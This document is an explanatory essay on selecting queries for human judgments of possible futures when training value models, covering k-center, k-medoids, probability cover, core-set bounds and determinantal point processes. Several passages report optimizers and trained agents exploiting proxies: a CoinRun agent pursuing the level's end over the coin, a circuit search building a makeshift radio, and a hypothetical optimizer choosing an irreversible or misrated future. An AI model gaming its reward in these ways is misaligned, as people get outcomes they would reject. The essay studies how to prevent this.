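# Diversity sampling and structured scenario matrices for choosing which possible futures to ask people about

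## Asking people to judge futures before they happen

A value model predicts how favorably people would judge a described future. Engineers build one by asking people to judge descriptions of possible futures, then training a model to match their answers and extend them to futures nobody has judged. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, call it a reward model. It usually guides an optimizer, a system that searches for the option the value model scores highest.

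A query is a described future, or a pair of them, that a person judges. People can answer perhaps a few thousand queries, but the number of futures that could be described is practically unlimited, so somebody has to choose which to ask about. Methods for choosing come from two fields. Machine-learning researchers use a model to turn each description into a list of numbers, then pick queries whose numbers are spread widely. Practitioners of foresight, the discipline of writing scenarios to help governments and companies plan, spread queries over factors they name in advance, such as privacy or the distribution of wealth.

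Asking the public about described futures is not new. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to take a survey that asked, among other things, which of 12 scenarios for the coming millennia they preferred. Twelve scenarios are easy to read through, but a model trained on answers about them would have to extrapolate to all other futures.

### Why ordinary experience falls short

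Learning values from ordinary life would be simpler, because judgments are plentiful and people know what they are talking about, but those judgments may not cover the outcomes a strong optimizer would produce. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses an old proposal to have a machine cause as much positive human emotion as possible, as measured by a recognizer of faces, voices and postures. Soares places the possible outcomes on three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost everything people have ever experienced lies in one small region of that space, where the human-shaped objects are humans about two metres tall. Within that region, the number of happy faces is a fair guide to how well things are going. The highest counts lie outside it, among vast numbers of tiny animatronic dolls, and no record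 of ordinary life contains a judgment of those.

Moral systems also agree on ordinary cases and diverge on extreme ones. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Scott Alexander, 2018) compares them to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area, which run together from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split toward opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all condemn stealing from the poor and approve of charity, but their answers have almost nothing in common when they are asked how to arrange a world in which people could do anything at all.

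Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, give a small example in which one can see exactly where the parting happens. It uses the trolley problem from moral philosophy. A train is heading towards some people, and the conductor can divert it to another track. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, wants the fewest people harmed. A deontologist, who judges actions by duties and prohibitions, will not harm anyone by diverting the train, even to save a larger number. Now suppose that in the common cases one of the tracks is empty, or else fewer people stand on the current track than on the other. With some numbers filled in for illustration:

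| People on current track | People on other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | divert | divert | common |
| 0 | 2 | stay | stay | common |
| 1 | 4 | stay | stay | common |
| 5 | 1 | divert | stay | rare |

More labels from the first three rows would not help, because even a million of them would fit both rules perfectly, and a value model trained on them could end up following either. One honest answer to the fourth row is enough to tell the rules apart. Spreading queries evenly would find such a row quickly. If each track holds between zero and five people, there are 36 possible states, and ten of them separate the two rules. Ten queries drawn independently, with every state equally likely, would miss all ten of those states only about 4 percent of the time. This supports diversity sampling, but it depends on the two head counts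 being the right things to vary. If people also cared whether the lone person had walked onto the track knowingly, no combination of head counts would reveal it.

Trained systems do fail like this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where the only reward comes from collecting a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run competently to the end and miss it. Placing the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels made this less likely. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that forms two hypotheses about the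 true reward, and suggests a query, in the sense used here, that shows a person two images, each scored highly by a different hypothesis. This agent found the coin 65 percent of the time, more than twice as often as a standard agent.

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* contains a serious objection to asking about remote futures at all. People formed their moral intuitions in familiar situations, where different moral principles mostly agree. Alexander reports that when the principles diverge, an outcome that follows one perfectly and abandons another feels repugnant, whichever one it follows. A person's answer about an extreme future may therefore reflect little more than the question's wording.

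There is some evidence that showing people consequences works better than asking for a first impression. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on feedback given straight after the conversation, and another on feedback given after the evaluator had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought really had 8K resolution. In a study with 200 people, participants liked the two assistants about equally at the time of the conversation (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). But on a measure of true utility, which runs from −1 for buying something unsuitable to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable item, the assistant with immediate feedback scored −0.16 and the one with simulated outcomes scored 0.43. Their regret rates were 0.64 and 0.23. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be perfect, so long as the system being judged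 cannot influence its errors. However, another language model stood in for the human evaluator during training, and a television's resolution is much easier to judge than a simulated century.

### The query loop

Judgments of described futures reach an optimizer through five steps.

1. Build a candidate pool, the set of possible queries. Human writers, a language model or a simulator can supply the descriptions.
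2. Choose from the pool as many queries as people have time to answer.
3. Collect the judgments, either a rating of one future or a choice between two.
4. Fit the value model to the judgments.
5. Hand the value model to an optimizer.

Steps 2 to 4 often repeat, since early answers can help researchers choose the next questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) carried out the first four steps on short descriptions of world states, with language models answering in place of people. Their pool held 500 outcomes, ranging from the gift of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and each query asked which of two outcomes the respondent would prefer. The researchers chose adaptively from the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring those likely to be most informative, and got higher accuracy than with the same number of random queries.

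To fit the value model, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and set the probability that a respondent prefers *x* to *y* at

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two averages are one unit apart and both variances equal 1, the respondent picks the better outcome about 76 percent of the time. Fitting means finding the averages and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices. Language models answer cheaply and do not get bored, so careful choice of pairs probably matters more with human respondents, though the experiment did not measure that.

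The choice of queries can cause problems at the fifth step. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), good prediction on the distribution that supplied the training data does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimizer produces. Engineers can test the value model on queries held back from training, and it may pass every time. But those queries come from the same pool as the training queries, and the optimizer may choose an option unlike anything in that pool.

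*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reviews algorithms that select their own training examples. It distinguishes between choosing from a pool and query synthesis, in which the algorithm writes new queries from scratch. Synthesis can reach cases that no pool contains, but people may be unable to make sense of them. When Baum and Lang used synthesized queries in 1992 to train a network on handwritten characters, many of the images shown to human labellers were meaningless hybrids of characters. A synthesized future could similarly be a fluent paragraph that describes no coherent world. Reddy and colleagues, who also synthesize queries, limit this risk by favouring behaviour that a learned model of the environment rates as likely. Choosing from a pool is safer in this respect, but it can only return what the pool's builders put in.

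### Embeddings, distance and the query budget

Spreading queries out requires a measure of how far apart two futures are. In machine learning, this distance can be measured with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a behaviour, and the numbers serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Items that a model represents as similar lie close together. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for programmers, describes lists of 1,536 or 3,072 numbers per text, depending on the model. OpenAI scales these lists so that every point lies exactly one unit from the origin. Two texts with identical embeddings are a distance of 0 apart, and two whose directions are at right angles are about 1.41 apart. A tight group of points represents futures that are nearly the same according to the embedding model, so asking about every one of them would produce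 mostly redundant answers.

The query budget is the number of judgments people can supply before money, time or patience runs out. It is often smaller than one would like. Settles notes that labelling recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording itself. Within a fixed budget, the choice of queries can matter a lot. In a toy problem from the same survey, a classifier had to separate two overlapping groups of points, 400 in all. It reached 70 percent accuracy with thirty labels on randomly chosen points, and 90 percent with thirty on points near its own dividing line. Unlike spreading queries out, picking points near the line relies on the line already being roughly in the right place. At the very start, when the model has little basis for estimating its uncertainty, spreading out is the more natural thing to try.

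### Eighty-one futures and a missing question

Suppose a team wants to know how people would like to live some decades after very capable AI arrives. The team describes each future by four factors, each with three levels.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Most adults have paid jobs | About half do | Almost nobody does |
| Distribution of wealth | Roughly equal | About as unequal as today | A few owners hold nearly everything |
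| Privacy | People decide who sees their data | Authorities need a court order to see it | Authorities see everything at all times |
| Lifespan | About 80 years | About 120 years | No fixed limit |

A configuration takes one level from each factor, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 configurations. If the levels are numbered in the order of the table, 1-2-2-1 is a world fairly like the present one, and 3-1-1-3 is a world of leisure, equality, privacy and very long lives. The simplest distance between two configurations is the number of factors on which they differ, and these two differ on all four. A patient person could rate all 81, but comparing all 3,240 pairs at two minutes each would take 108 hours. Ten factors with three levels each would give 59,049 configurations.

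The team's descriptions don't say whether people can still reverse earlier decisions. Each of the 81 configurations has one version that a later generation could change and another that nobody can. Respondents who read about 3-1-1-3 will probably assume that people could undo the arrangement if it went badly, but the value model then applies their approval to both versions. An optimizer searching for the surest way to reach and maintain 3-1-1-3 may well select the version that nobody can change, because the score doesn't penalize it. Asking about all 81 configurations would not have prevented this.

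### Learned dimensions and named dimensions

The four factors are named dimensions. People chose them, can dispute the list, and can easily see which combinations nobody has asked about. An embedding has learned dimensions, which come from training a model and which nobody chose individually. Reversibility, for example, is absent from the table until someone adds a row for it. In an embedding, two descriptions of the same world will normally get slightly different lists of numbers if one adds that nobody can amend the constitution any more. This advantage is fragile, because the extra sentence must already be in the pool, and it may move the point less than a change of tone or setting would. In that case, a method that spreads queries by distance will use its queries to cover differences in tone and setting.

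The two kinds of dimension can also be combined. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. After adding slanted variants and discarding failures, they had more than 410,000 scenarios. They embedded the scenarios and used the distances between them to select a diverse subset, giving extra weight to those where twelve language models gave conflicting responses. The models' responses diverged substantially on over 70,000 scenarios. The researchers wanted to find gaps in the written principles that developers train their models on, and no person judged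 the scenarios, but a team collecting human judgments could build its queries the same way. However, the list covers values that come up when people talk to a chatbot, and decisions that bind later generations may not come up often in those conversations.

Soares warned in 2015 that a training set may cover every relevant dimension anyone can think of and still miss some that matter. One of his examples is a circuit-design experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a search program had to produce an oscillator. The program turned the printed tracks on the real circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. It would have designed an ordinary oscillating circuit if it had worked on an abstract model of the board with every feature that people thought relevant.

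In the trolley example, spanning the chosen dimensions also covers what an optimizer would exploit, because the two head counts contain the whole disagreement. Reversibility is missing from the table, so whether it is covered depends on how it relates to the dimensions that are there. If arrangements that nobody can change always came with total surveillance, questions about privacy would happen to reveal part of the problem. But if such arrangements can come with any of the 81 configurations, including the ones people like best, those questions would reveal none of it.

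## Clustering and covering a pool of candidate futures

Once every candidate has a position, whether from an embedding or from named factors, a team can measure how well a few queries represent the rest of the pool. One measure is the covering radius, the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest query. If it is small, no candidate is far from one that a person has judged. Another is the mean distance from each candidate to its nearest query. If that is small, most candidates are close to a judged one, though a few may be very far away. The two measures often favour different queries.

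### Three selection rules

The k-center problem is to find the set of *k* queries with the smallest covering radius. Finding the best set is intractable for large pools, so programmers normally use a shortcut called greedy farthest-first traversal.

1. Start with any candidate as the first query.
2. For every other candidate, measure the distance to its nearest query so far.
3. Add the candidate for which that distance is largest.
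4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

The shortcut's radius is never more than twice the best possible one. Suppose the shortcut stops with *k* queries and a radius of *r*. Those queries and the candidate farthest from them make *k* + 1 candidates, any two of which are at least *r* apart. For any set of *k* queries, two of these *k* + 1 candidates must share the same nearest query. Since they are at least *r* apart, that query is at least *r*/2 away from one of them. Therefore, no set of *k* queries can have a radius below *r*/2.

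The earlier example of 81 configurations shows the shortcut at its worst. If distance is the number of factors on which two configurations differ, the shortcut begins with three configurations that share no level, such as 1-1-1-1, 2-2-2-2 and 3-3-3-3. Every configuration then differs from its nearest query in at most two factors, so the radius is 2, and six more greedy picks don't reduce it. A set of nine in which any two configurations share exactly one level would reduce the radius to 1, but the shortcut cannot pick that set because its first three picks share no level.

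K-medoids minimizes the mean distance instead, an objective some authors call k-median. A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the other members. It is always a real candidate, which matters here because paragraphs can't be averaged into something to show a respondent. The greedy version adds, at each step, the candidate that reduces the mean distance most. Another version alternates between assigning candidates to their nearest medoid and choosing a new medoid for each group. According to *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024), the alternating version often gets stuck on poor solutions, while an older algorithm, Partitioning Around Medoids, gives better groups but takes much longer.

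*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a third rule, probability cover. A query covers every candidate within a distance fixed in advance, called the ball size. The goal is to cover as many candidates as possible, even if some stay uncovered. The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the candidate whose ball contains the most uncovered candidates and marks them all as covered. It always covers at least 63 percent as many candidates as the best set of queries would.

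Yehuda and colleagues set the ball size for images that fall into a known number of classes. They sorted the pool into that many clusters, treated the clusters as provisional labels, and took the largest ball size at which 95 percent of the balls contained only one label. Futures that people rate on a scale have no natural number of classes, so a team asking about them would need another way to set the ball size.

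### Twenty-one candidates on a line

Suppose an embedding has one dimension, with ten candidates at 0, ten at 4 and one at 20, and the team can make at most two queries.

Farthest-first traversal starting at 0 places its second query at the lone candidate, which is 20 away, because the second group is only 4 away. Starting anywhere else gives the same radius. Greedy k-medoids first picks a candidate at 4, from which the distances to all the others add up to 56, compared with 60 from 0. It then picks 0, which reduces that total by 40, while picking 20 would reduce it by only 16. Probability cover can give either answer, depending on the ball size. With a ball size of 1, each group needs its own query and the lone candidate stays uncovered, but with a ball size of 4, one query covers both groups and the other can cover the lone candidate.

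| Queries at | Rules that choose them | Covering radius | Mean distance | Candidates within 1 of a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | k-center; probability cover with ball size 4 | 4 | 1.90 | 11 of 21 |
| 0 and 4 | k-medoids; probability cover with ball size 1 | 16 | 0.76 | 20 of 21 |

A third query would end the disagreement, since it would be enough to ask about all three positions.

Which pair is better depends on what the value model is for. Suppose people would rate the futures at 0 as 2, those at 4 as 6, and the outlier as −10, and the value model gives each candidate the rating of its nearest query. These ratings change by one point per unit of distance, so the errors match the distances in the table. With queries at 0 and 4, the average error is 0.76 points. With queries at 0 and 20, it is 1.90 points, because the model underrates each of the ten futures at 4 by 4 points.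 K-medoids is therefore the better rule for predicting what people think of a typical future in the pool.

But its value model also gives the outlier a score of 6, level with the best futures available. An optimizer could pick the outlier as easily as any of those, and people would hate the result. The k-center value model scores the outlier correctly, so the optimizer picks a future worth 2 or 6. There is therefore a decent case for accepting worse predictions on ordinary futures when an optimizer will search the value model, although a general guarantee needs further conditions, discussed later.

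The case for k-center is weaker if the outlier is junk. A pool of a few thousand machine-written futures will probably contain some that are garbled or self-contradictory, and these may well be far from everything else. If so, k-center would use its first queries on them.

K-medoids has a different weakness. Its choices depend on how many near-copies of each future the pool contains. If each group had three candidates instead of ten, queries at 0 and 4 would leave a total distance of 16, and queries at 0 and 20 would leave only 12, so k-medoids would choose the outlier too. For photographs, the size of a group may be a fair guide to how often such images turn up in practice, but for described futures it may reflect little more than the habits of the people or models that wrote the descriptions. It therefore seems wise to remove paraphrases before running k-medoids.

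### The core-set bound

The usual argument for k-center comes from Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They were looking for a core-set, meaning a small labelled part of a pool from which an image classifier would learn nearly as well as from labels for the whole pool. They measured success by the gap between the model's average loss on the whole pool and its average loss on the labelled items, where loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. With probability at least 1 − γ,

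gap ≤ *r* (λ_ℓ + λ_η *L* *C*) + √( *L*² log(1/γ) / (2*n*) )

Here *r* is the covering radius, *n* is the number of items in the pool, *C* is the number of classes and *L* is the largest possible loss. The other symbols belong to the assumptions:

- The items and their labels are independent draws from a single distribution.
- Moving one unit through the space changes the model's loss, for any given label, by at most λ_ℓ.
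- The same move changes the probability of each label by at most λ_η.
- Every item in the pool lies within *r* of a labelled item.
- The model has zero loss on every labelled item.

The bound comes from comparing each unlabelled item with its nearest labelled item, which is at most *r* away. The loss at the labelled item is zero. Moving to the unlabelled one can add up to *r*λ_ℓ because the model may fit worse there, and up to *r*λ_η*LC* because the true label may be different. Averaging over the pool gives the first term. The second term allows for random variation in the labels and shrinks as the pool grows. Of these quantities, only *r* depends directly on which items are labelled, so Sener and Savarese proposed making it as small as possible, which is the k-center problem.

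The argument doesn't really support k-center specifically, though. The proof uses each unlabelled item's own distance to a labelled one, and replaces these distances with the largest only at the end. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (Chilamkur and Hochbaum, 2026) describes a result by Bodine and Hochbaum that keeps the individual distances and gives the same bound with the mean distance in place of *r*. On the line, queries at 0 and 20 give the smaller radius (4 against 16), but queries at 0 and 4 give the smaller mean distance (0.76 against 1.90). The mean version of the bound is also always at least as tight. Choosing worst-case coverage therefore requires a separate reason, such as the presence of an optimizer.

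Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, points out that the proof requires zero loss for every label that a labelled item could have received, not just the one it did receive. In his example, every item's label is an independent coin flip, somebody labels one item, and the model predicts that label everywhere. The model has no loss on its training data, and neither its loss for a given label nor the label probabilities vary across the space, so both λs are zero. The right-hand side is then close to zero for a large pool, yet the model is wrong about half the time.

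This is a technicality for photographs of handwritten digits, since nearly everyone agrees on what a digit is, but it could be an obstacle for futures, because two reasonable people may read the same description and disagree about whether they would want to live there. In that case, one answer is not enough to determine a future's label, and the bound does not apply as it stands. Asking several people about each future and modelling the average would help, but the team could then ask about fewer futures.

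### Testing the bound

Sener and Savarese tested their k-center method on three image-recognition tasks, labelling thousands of images. It was more accurate than random selection and every other method they tried. They found k-medoids ineffective and suggested that it picks images from crowded regions that the initial random sample already covers, and so misses the tails of the distribution.

Sener and Savarese recommended a modified k-center method. It starts from the greedy solution and uses an exact solver to reduce the radius, while letting the solver ignore up to one unlabelled image in 10,000. This allowance deals with junk, but it could be risky for futures because the solver cannot tell a garbled description from a coherent description of a terrible future. On the line, a solver allowed to ignore a single candidate will query 0 and 4, which gives a radius of zero for the remaining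 candidates. Sener and Savarese got slightly better accuracy from exact solutions than from greedy ones, but Chilamkur and Hochbaum report that Bodine and Hochbaum found exact k-center did worse than greedy. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rule works because it reduces the radius.

Equilbey tested that idea more directly by checking whether selections with a smaller radius have a smaller gap. He used three pools: 600 points in a plane from two overlapping Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, 1,297 small images of digits, and 2,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For MNIST he tried eight distances. Four, including plain differences between pixels, used no labels, and the other four came from networks trained on between 100 and 20,000 other labelled images. Each run began with 20 labelled points chosen at random and added between 8 and 128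 more by random selection, greedy k-center or greedy k-medoids. He then fitted a simple classifier, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

For the two image pools, he first worked out how small the radius would have to be for the bound to be informative. Even in an improved version of the bound without the factor *C*, the radius must at least be smaller than the smallest distance between two images with different labels. To reach that radius, k-center had to label 54 percent of the pool on digits and between 88 and 93 percent on MNIST, depending on the distance. By then the problem is already solved, because every remaining image has the same label as its nearest labelled neighbour. With the original constant, the radius would have to be ten times smaller still, which is less than the distance between the two closest images in the pool, so every image would have to be labelled. In the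 actual runs on image pools with fixed distances, the right-hand side of the original bound was always above 10, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

A bound that is far too loose can still rank selections correctly, so Equilbey also compared selections in pairs, counting how often the one with the smaller radius had the larger gap. The results were inconsistent across datasets. A smaller radius went with a smaller gap on digits at the larger budgets, but tended to go with a larger gap on the Gaussian pool and on MNIST pixels. On MNIST pixels, k-center's mean distance was larger than random selection's, because its labels went to isolated images, which left most of the pool farther from any labelled image.

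On both image pools, k-medoids was more accurate than random selection under every distance, including one from a small network retrained after each batch of labels. On the Gaussian pool, where the two classes overlap, the choice of rule made little difference. K-center was less accurate than random selection with the four MNIST distances that used no labels, but more accurate on both image pools with the distance from the retrained network. The quality of the distance therefore seems to matter at least as much as the rule.

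The study is small and compares only three selection rules. No run used more than 148 labels, most classifiers were linear, and most runs chose all their queries in a single round. Equilbey notes that large networks trained on large pools, the setting where core-set selection began, may behave differently.

More importantly for value models, these tests concern labels on images (or on points in a plane), and none involves a person judging a future. They also score each rule by its average performance over items like those in the pool. That is a sensible way to test a digit reader, but it favours rules that do well in crowded regions. On the line, k-medoids would easily score best on such a test, because rating one terrible future as 6 adds less than a point to the average error. A test suited to value models would have to check which future an optimizer picks and how good that future really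 is.

### Small and large budgets

Sener and Savarese found k-medoids ineffective with thousands of labels, and Equilbey found it useful with at most 148. Both results may well be right. Yehuda and colleagues explain why small and large budgets call for different rules, using a bound on the error of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled item:

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

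Coverage is the probability that an item lies within a given radius of a labelled item. Purity is the probability that all items within that radius of an item share its label. Increasing the radius raises coverage and lowers purity.

In the line example, suppose people approve of the ten futures at 0 and disapprove of the ten at 4. With two queries and a ball size of 1, coverage is 20 out of 21 and every ball is pure, so the bound is about 5 percent. Full coverage with two queries would require a ball size of 4. Every ball except the outlier's would then contain both labels, and the bound would rise to 95 percent. With three queries, full coverage is possible at a ball size of 1, and the bound falls to zero.

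With a small budget, full coverage requires balls so large that they mix dissimilar points together. It is better to use probability cover, which fixes a reasonable ball size and covers as many points as possible. With a large budget, full coverage is feasible, and k-center finds the smallest balls that achieve it. In the paper's illustration, with 600 points and only five queries, k-center picks only outliers.

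Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, fit this account. When they chose the first 100 images to label, probability cover gave better accuracy than k-center. When they started with 1,000 randomly chosen labeled images and added 1,000 more, only probability cover clearly improved on random selection. When they started with 5,000 and added 5,000, as in the original core-set experiments, k-center improved on random selection and probability cover was the least effective. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) describes a similar reversal, in which labeling typical examples works better when there are few labels and labeling examples the model is uncertain about works better when there are many.

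A team rarely knows in advance whether its budget counts as low or high. Bae and colleagues note that the boundary depends heavily on the data and the model, and they offer a single method that moves from one regime to the other. It scores a set of queries by how well they cover the pool, weighting each candidate by the model's uncertainty about it. At the start, a calibration step makes the uncertainty nearly equal everywhere, so the method simply covers the pool. As labels accumulate, the uncertainties differ more, and the method shrinks the radius of its balls to the smallest distance between any two labelled items. Each query then covers little apart from itself, so the method picks the most uncertain candidates. On five image collections, it matched or beat the alternatives in nearly every test.

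It also avoids the hard edge of a ball. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) defines a smooth version of coverage, in which a query's coverage fades with distance. Probability cover is the special case in which coverage drops from full to nothing at the ball's edge. On the line, probability cover switches to the outlier once the ball size reaches 4. If coverage fades along a bell curve instead, it switches only when the width reaches about 15, so a moderate mistake in setting the width does no harm.

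A few thousand answers is a large budget for ten kinds of photograph but probably a small one for futures, which can differ in many more ways. If so, these results suggest favouring typical queries, at least at first. But the danger from an optimizer lies mostly in the untypical ones. One compromise would be to choose most queries by k-medoids or probability cover and reserve the rest for farthest-first picks, with a person discarding the garbled ones. None of these experiments tested such a split.

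### What the distance measures

All three rules take the distance between candidates as given. Chilamkur and Hochbaum tested greedy k-center with different distances, mostly on tables of numerical data, with 100 repetitions per dataset. When they measured distance on the raw features, k-center was sometimes much worse than random selection. On an artificial dataset called Ringnorm, a classifier with 400 labels reached 73.5 percent accuracy when k-center chose which points to label and 93.1 percent when they were chosen at random. Chilamkur and Hochbaum attribute such failures to outliers and noisy features unrelated to the labels. An embedding of futures could fail in the same way if unusual prose or an unusual setting puts a description far from the rest.

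*Fermat ProbCover* (Bhusal, Do and colleagues, 2026) adapts the distance between items to the shape of the pool. It measures distance along a path that hops from item to item, and raises the length of each hop to a power before adding them up, so that long hops count for much more than short ones. With a power of 3, a single hop of 4 units adds 64 to the distance, while four hops of 1 unit add 4 in total. Items in the same dense, curved group end up close together, and items on opposite sides of an empty gap end up far apart. With very few labels, probability cover using this distance beat the ordinary version on most of eight datasets, though Bhusal and colleagues had to tune the ball size for each one.

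This distance measure suits classes that form separate clumps, but it could backfire for futures. Forty hops of 1 unit add up to a distance of 40, which is less than the distance it assigns to a single hop of 4 units. If a pool contained a long series of small steps from today's privacy laws to total surveillance, the two ends would therefore count as closer together than two similar futures with no others between them. People's ratings could change completely from one end of that series to the other.

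Chilamkur and Hochbaum got their best results with a distance based on the model's own predictions. They trained a classifier on the labels collected so far and treated two items as close if it gave them similar probabilities for each class. This raised accuracy on Ringnorm to 95.5 percent and helped on nearly every other dataset. The clear exception with few labels was Madelon, an artificial dataset on which the classifier's accuracy was still close to chance and the method did worse than random selection.

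For a value model, the equivalent would be to measure distance between predicted ratings. K-center would then no longer select futures for differences in prose style, since these would not affect a competent value model's ratings, but it would also miss any difference that the model has not yet learned to reflect in its ratings. For instance, if the ratings do not yet depend on reversibility, the reversible and irreversible versions of one configuration would be at distance zero, so after a query about the first, k-center would pass over the second.

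## Determinantal point processes

K-center and k-medoids look for a set of queries that lies close to the rest of the pool, whereas a determinantal point process (DPP) favours queries that differ from one another. A DPP is a probability distribution over subsets of the pool that makes subsets of similar items unlikely. The idea comes from physics and random matrix theory. Kulesza and Taskar (2012) write in *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* that a DPP describes exactly how certain quantum particles repel each other, and they apply the same mathematics to tasks such as picking search results that cover several meanings of a search term.

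### Determinants and volume

A DPP starts from a matrix *L* with one row and one column for each candidate. The entry *L*ᵢⱼ says how similar candidates *i* and *j* are. To find the probability of a set *A*, keep only the rows and columns that belong to its members, and take the determinant of the smaller matrix *L*_A that remains:

P(*A*) ∝ det(*L*_A)

For two candidates, the determinant is *L*ᵢᵢ*L*ⱼⱼ − *L*ᵢⱼ². If each candidate has a similarity of 1 to itself, this equals 1 minus the square of their similarity to each other.

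Suppose a pool holds three futures. A and B describe total surveillance in slightly different words, and C describes very long lives. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The probabilities when choosing two queries are as follows.

| Pair | Similarity | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.19 | 9% |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.99 | 46% |
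| B and C | 0.1 | 0.99 | 46% |

Choosing at random would produce the near-duplicate pair a third of the time.

Geometrically, the determinant is the square of an area or volume. Each future is an arrow of length 1 from a common starting point, and the similarity of two futures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A and B are 26 degrees apart, so they form the sides of a thin parallelogram with an area of 0.44, and the determinant is the square of that, 0.19. A and C are 84 degrees apart and form something close to a square. Three arrows form a slanted box, and larger sets form its equivalent in more dimensions. The similarities must be ones that some set of arrows could have, a condition called positive semidefiniteness. Similarities computed as dot products of embeddings always meet it.

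An ordinary DPP doesn't fix the number of queries, which is awkward for a team with a fixed budget. In the example, it would choose no futures 16 percent of the time, one 47 percent, two 34 percent and all three 3 percent. Kulesza and Taskar address this with the *k*-DPP, which allows only sets of exactly *k* items and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. They also show that it can express some distributions that no ordinary DPP can. From here on, DPP means this fixed-size version.

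### Quality and diversity

A future can be unlike all the others and still not be worth asking about, perhaps because it is garbled or because everyone would give the same answer. Kulesza and Taskar deal with this by splitting each entry of the matrix into two parts:

*L*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ *S*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ

Here *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity, and *q*ᵢ is a quality score for how much the team wants candidate *i*. The score changes the arrow's length but not its direction. The determinant for a set *A* is det(*S*_A) times the product of its members' squared scores.

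High scores can outweigh similarity. If A and B each have a score of 2 and C has a score of 1, the probability of choosing the near-duplicate pair rises from 9 to 28 percent. It reaches 46 percent if A and B each have a score of 3. A and B become the most probable pair once their scores pass about 2.3. Exact duplicates are never chosen together, because their determinant is zero whatever their scores.

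The scores can come from a formula or from data. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza, 2012) fits a DPP to labelled examples to summarize news, where the chosen sentences should be relevant but not repetitive. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. A team could presumably do the same for described futures, but would first need examples of good sets of queries.

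Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, add two settings that control the balance between diversity and scores. They raise det(*S*_A) to the power α and each score to the power 2γ. In the example with equal scores, raising α from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of the near-duplicate pair from 9 to 2 percent. Setting γ to zero removes the effect of the scores.

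### Drawing a set at random

An algorithm can draw a set with exactly the right probabilities without listing every set. It uses the eigenvectors of *L*, which are perpendicular directions that together account for all the similarities. Each eigenvector has an entry for every candidate and an eigenvalue that measures how much of the total it accounts for.

1. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
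2. Choose *k* eigenvectors at random, so that each possible choice has a probability proportional to the product of its eigenvalues.
3. Pick a candidate with probability proportional to the sum of its squared entries in the chosen eigenvectors.
4. Replace the chosen eigenvectors with one fewer perpendicular vectors of length 1, which span the part of the same space where the picked candidate's entry is zero.
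5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are *k* candidates.

For the three futures, the eigenvalues are about 1.92, 0.98 and 0.10. The first eigenvector roughly represents what A and B have in common, the second represents C, and the third represents the difference between A and B. Step 2 selects the first two eigenvectors 87 percent of the time, and the procedure then always ends with C and either A or B. It can produce A and B together only if step 2 selects the third eigenvector.

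The first step is slow for large pools, because the matrix for 500,000 candidates has 250 billion entries. When candidates have fairly short lists of features, Kulesza and Taskar use a smaller matrix with one row per feature instead of one per candidate. The smaller matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues. If even that matrix is too large, they compress the features with random projections. Bıyık and colleagues sample approximately. They start from a set with a large determinant and repeatedly swap one item for another, in a way that makes the probability of ending with any given set approach the correct value.

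### Searching for the most probable set

A team may prefer the single most probable set, called the mode, to a random draw. Finding the mode is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every pool. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose 10 queries from 200, and checking them all at a million a second would take about 700 years. Even getting within a factor of 2^(*ck*) of the largest determinant is NP-hard for some positive constant *c*.

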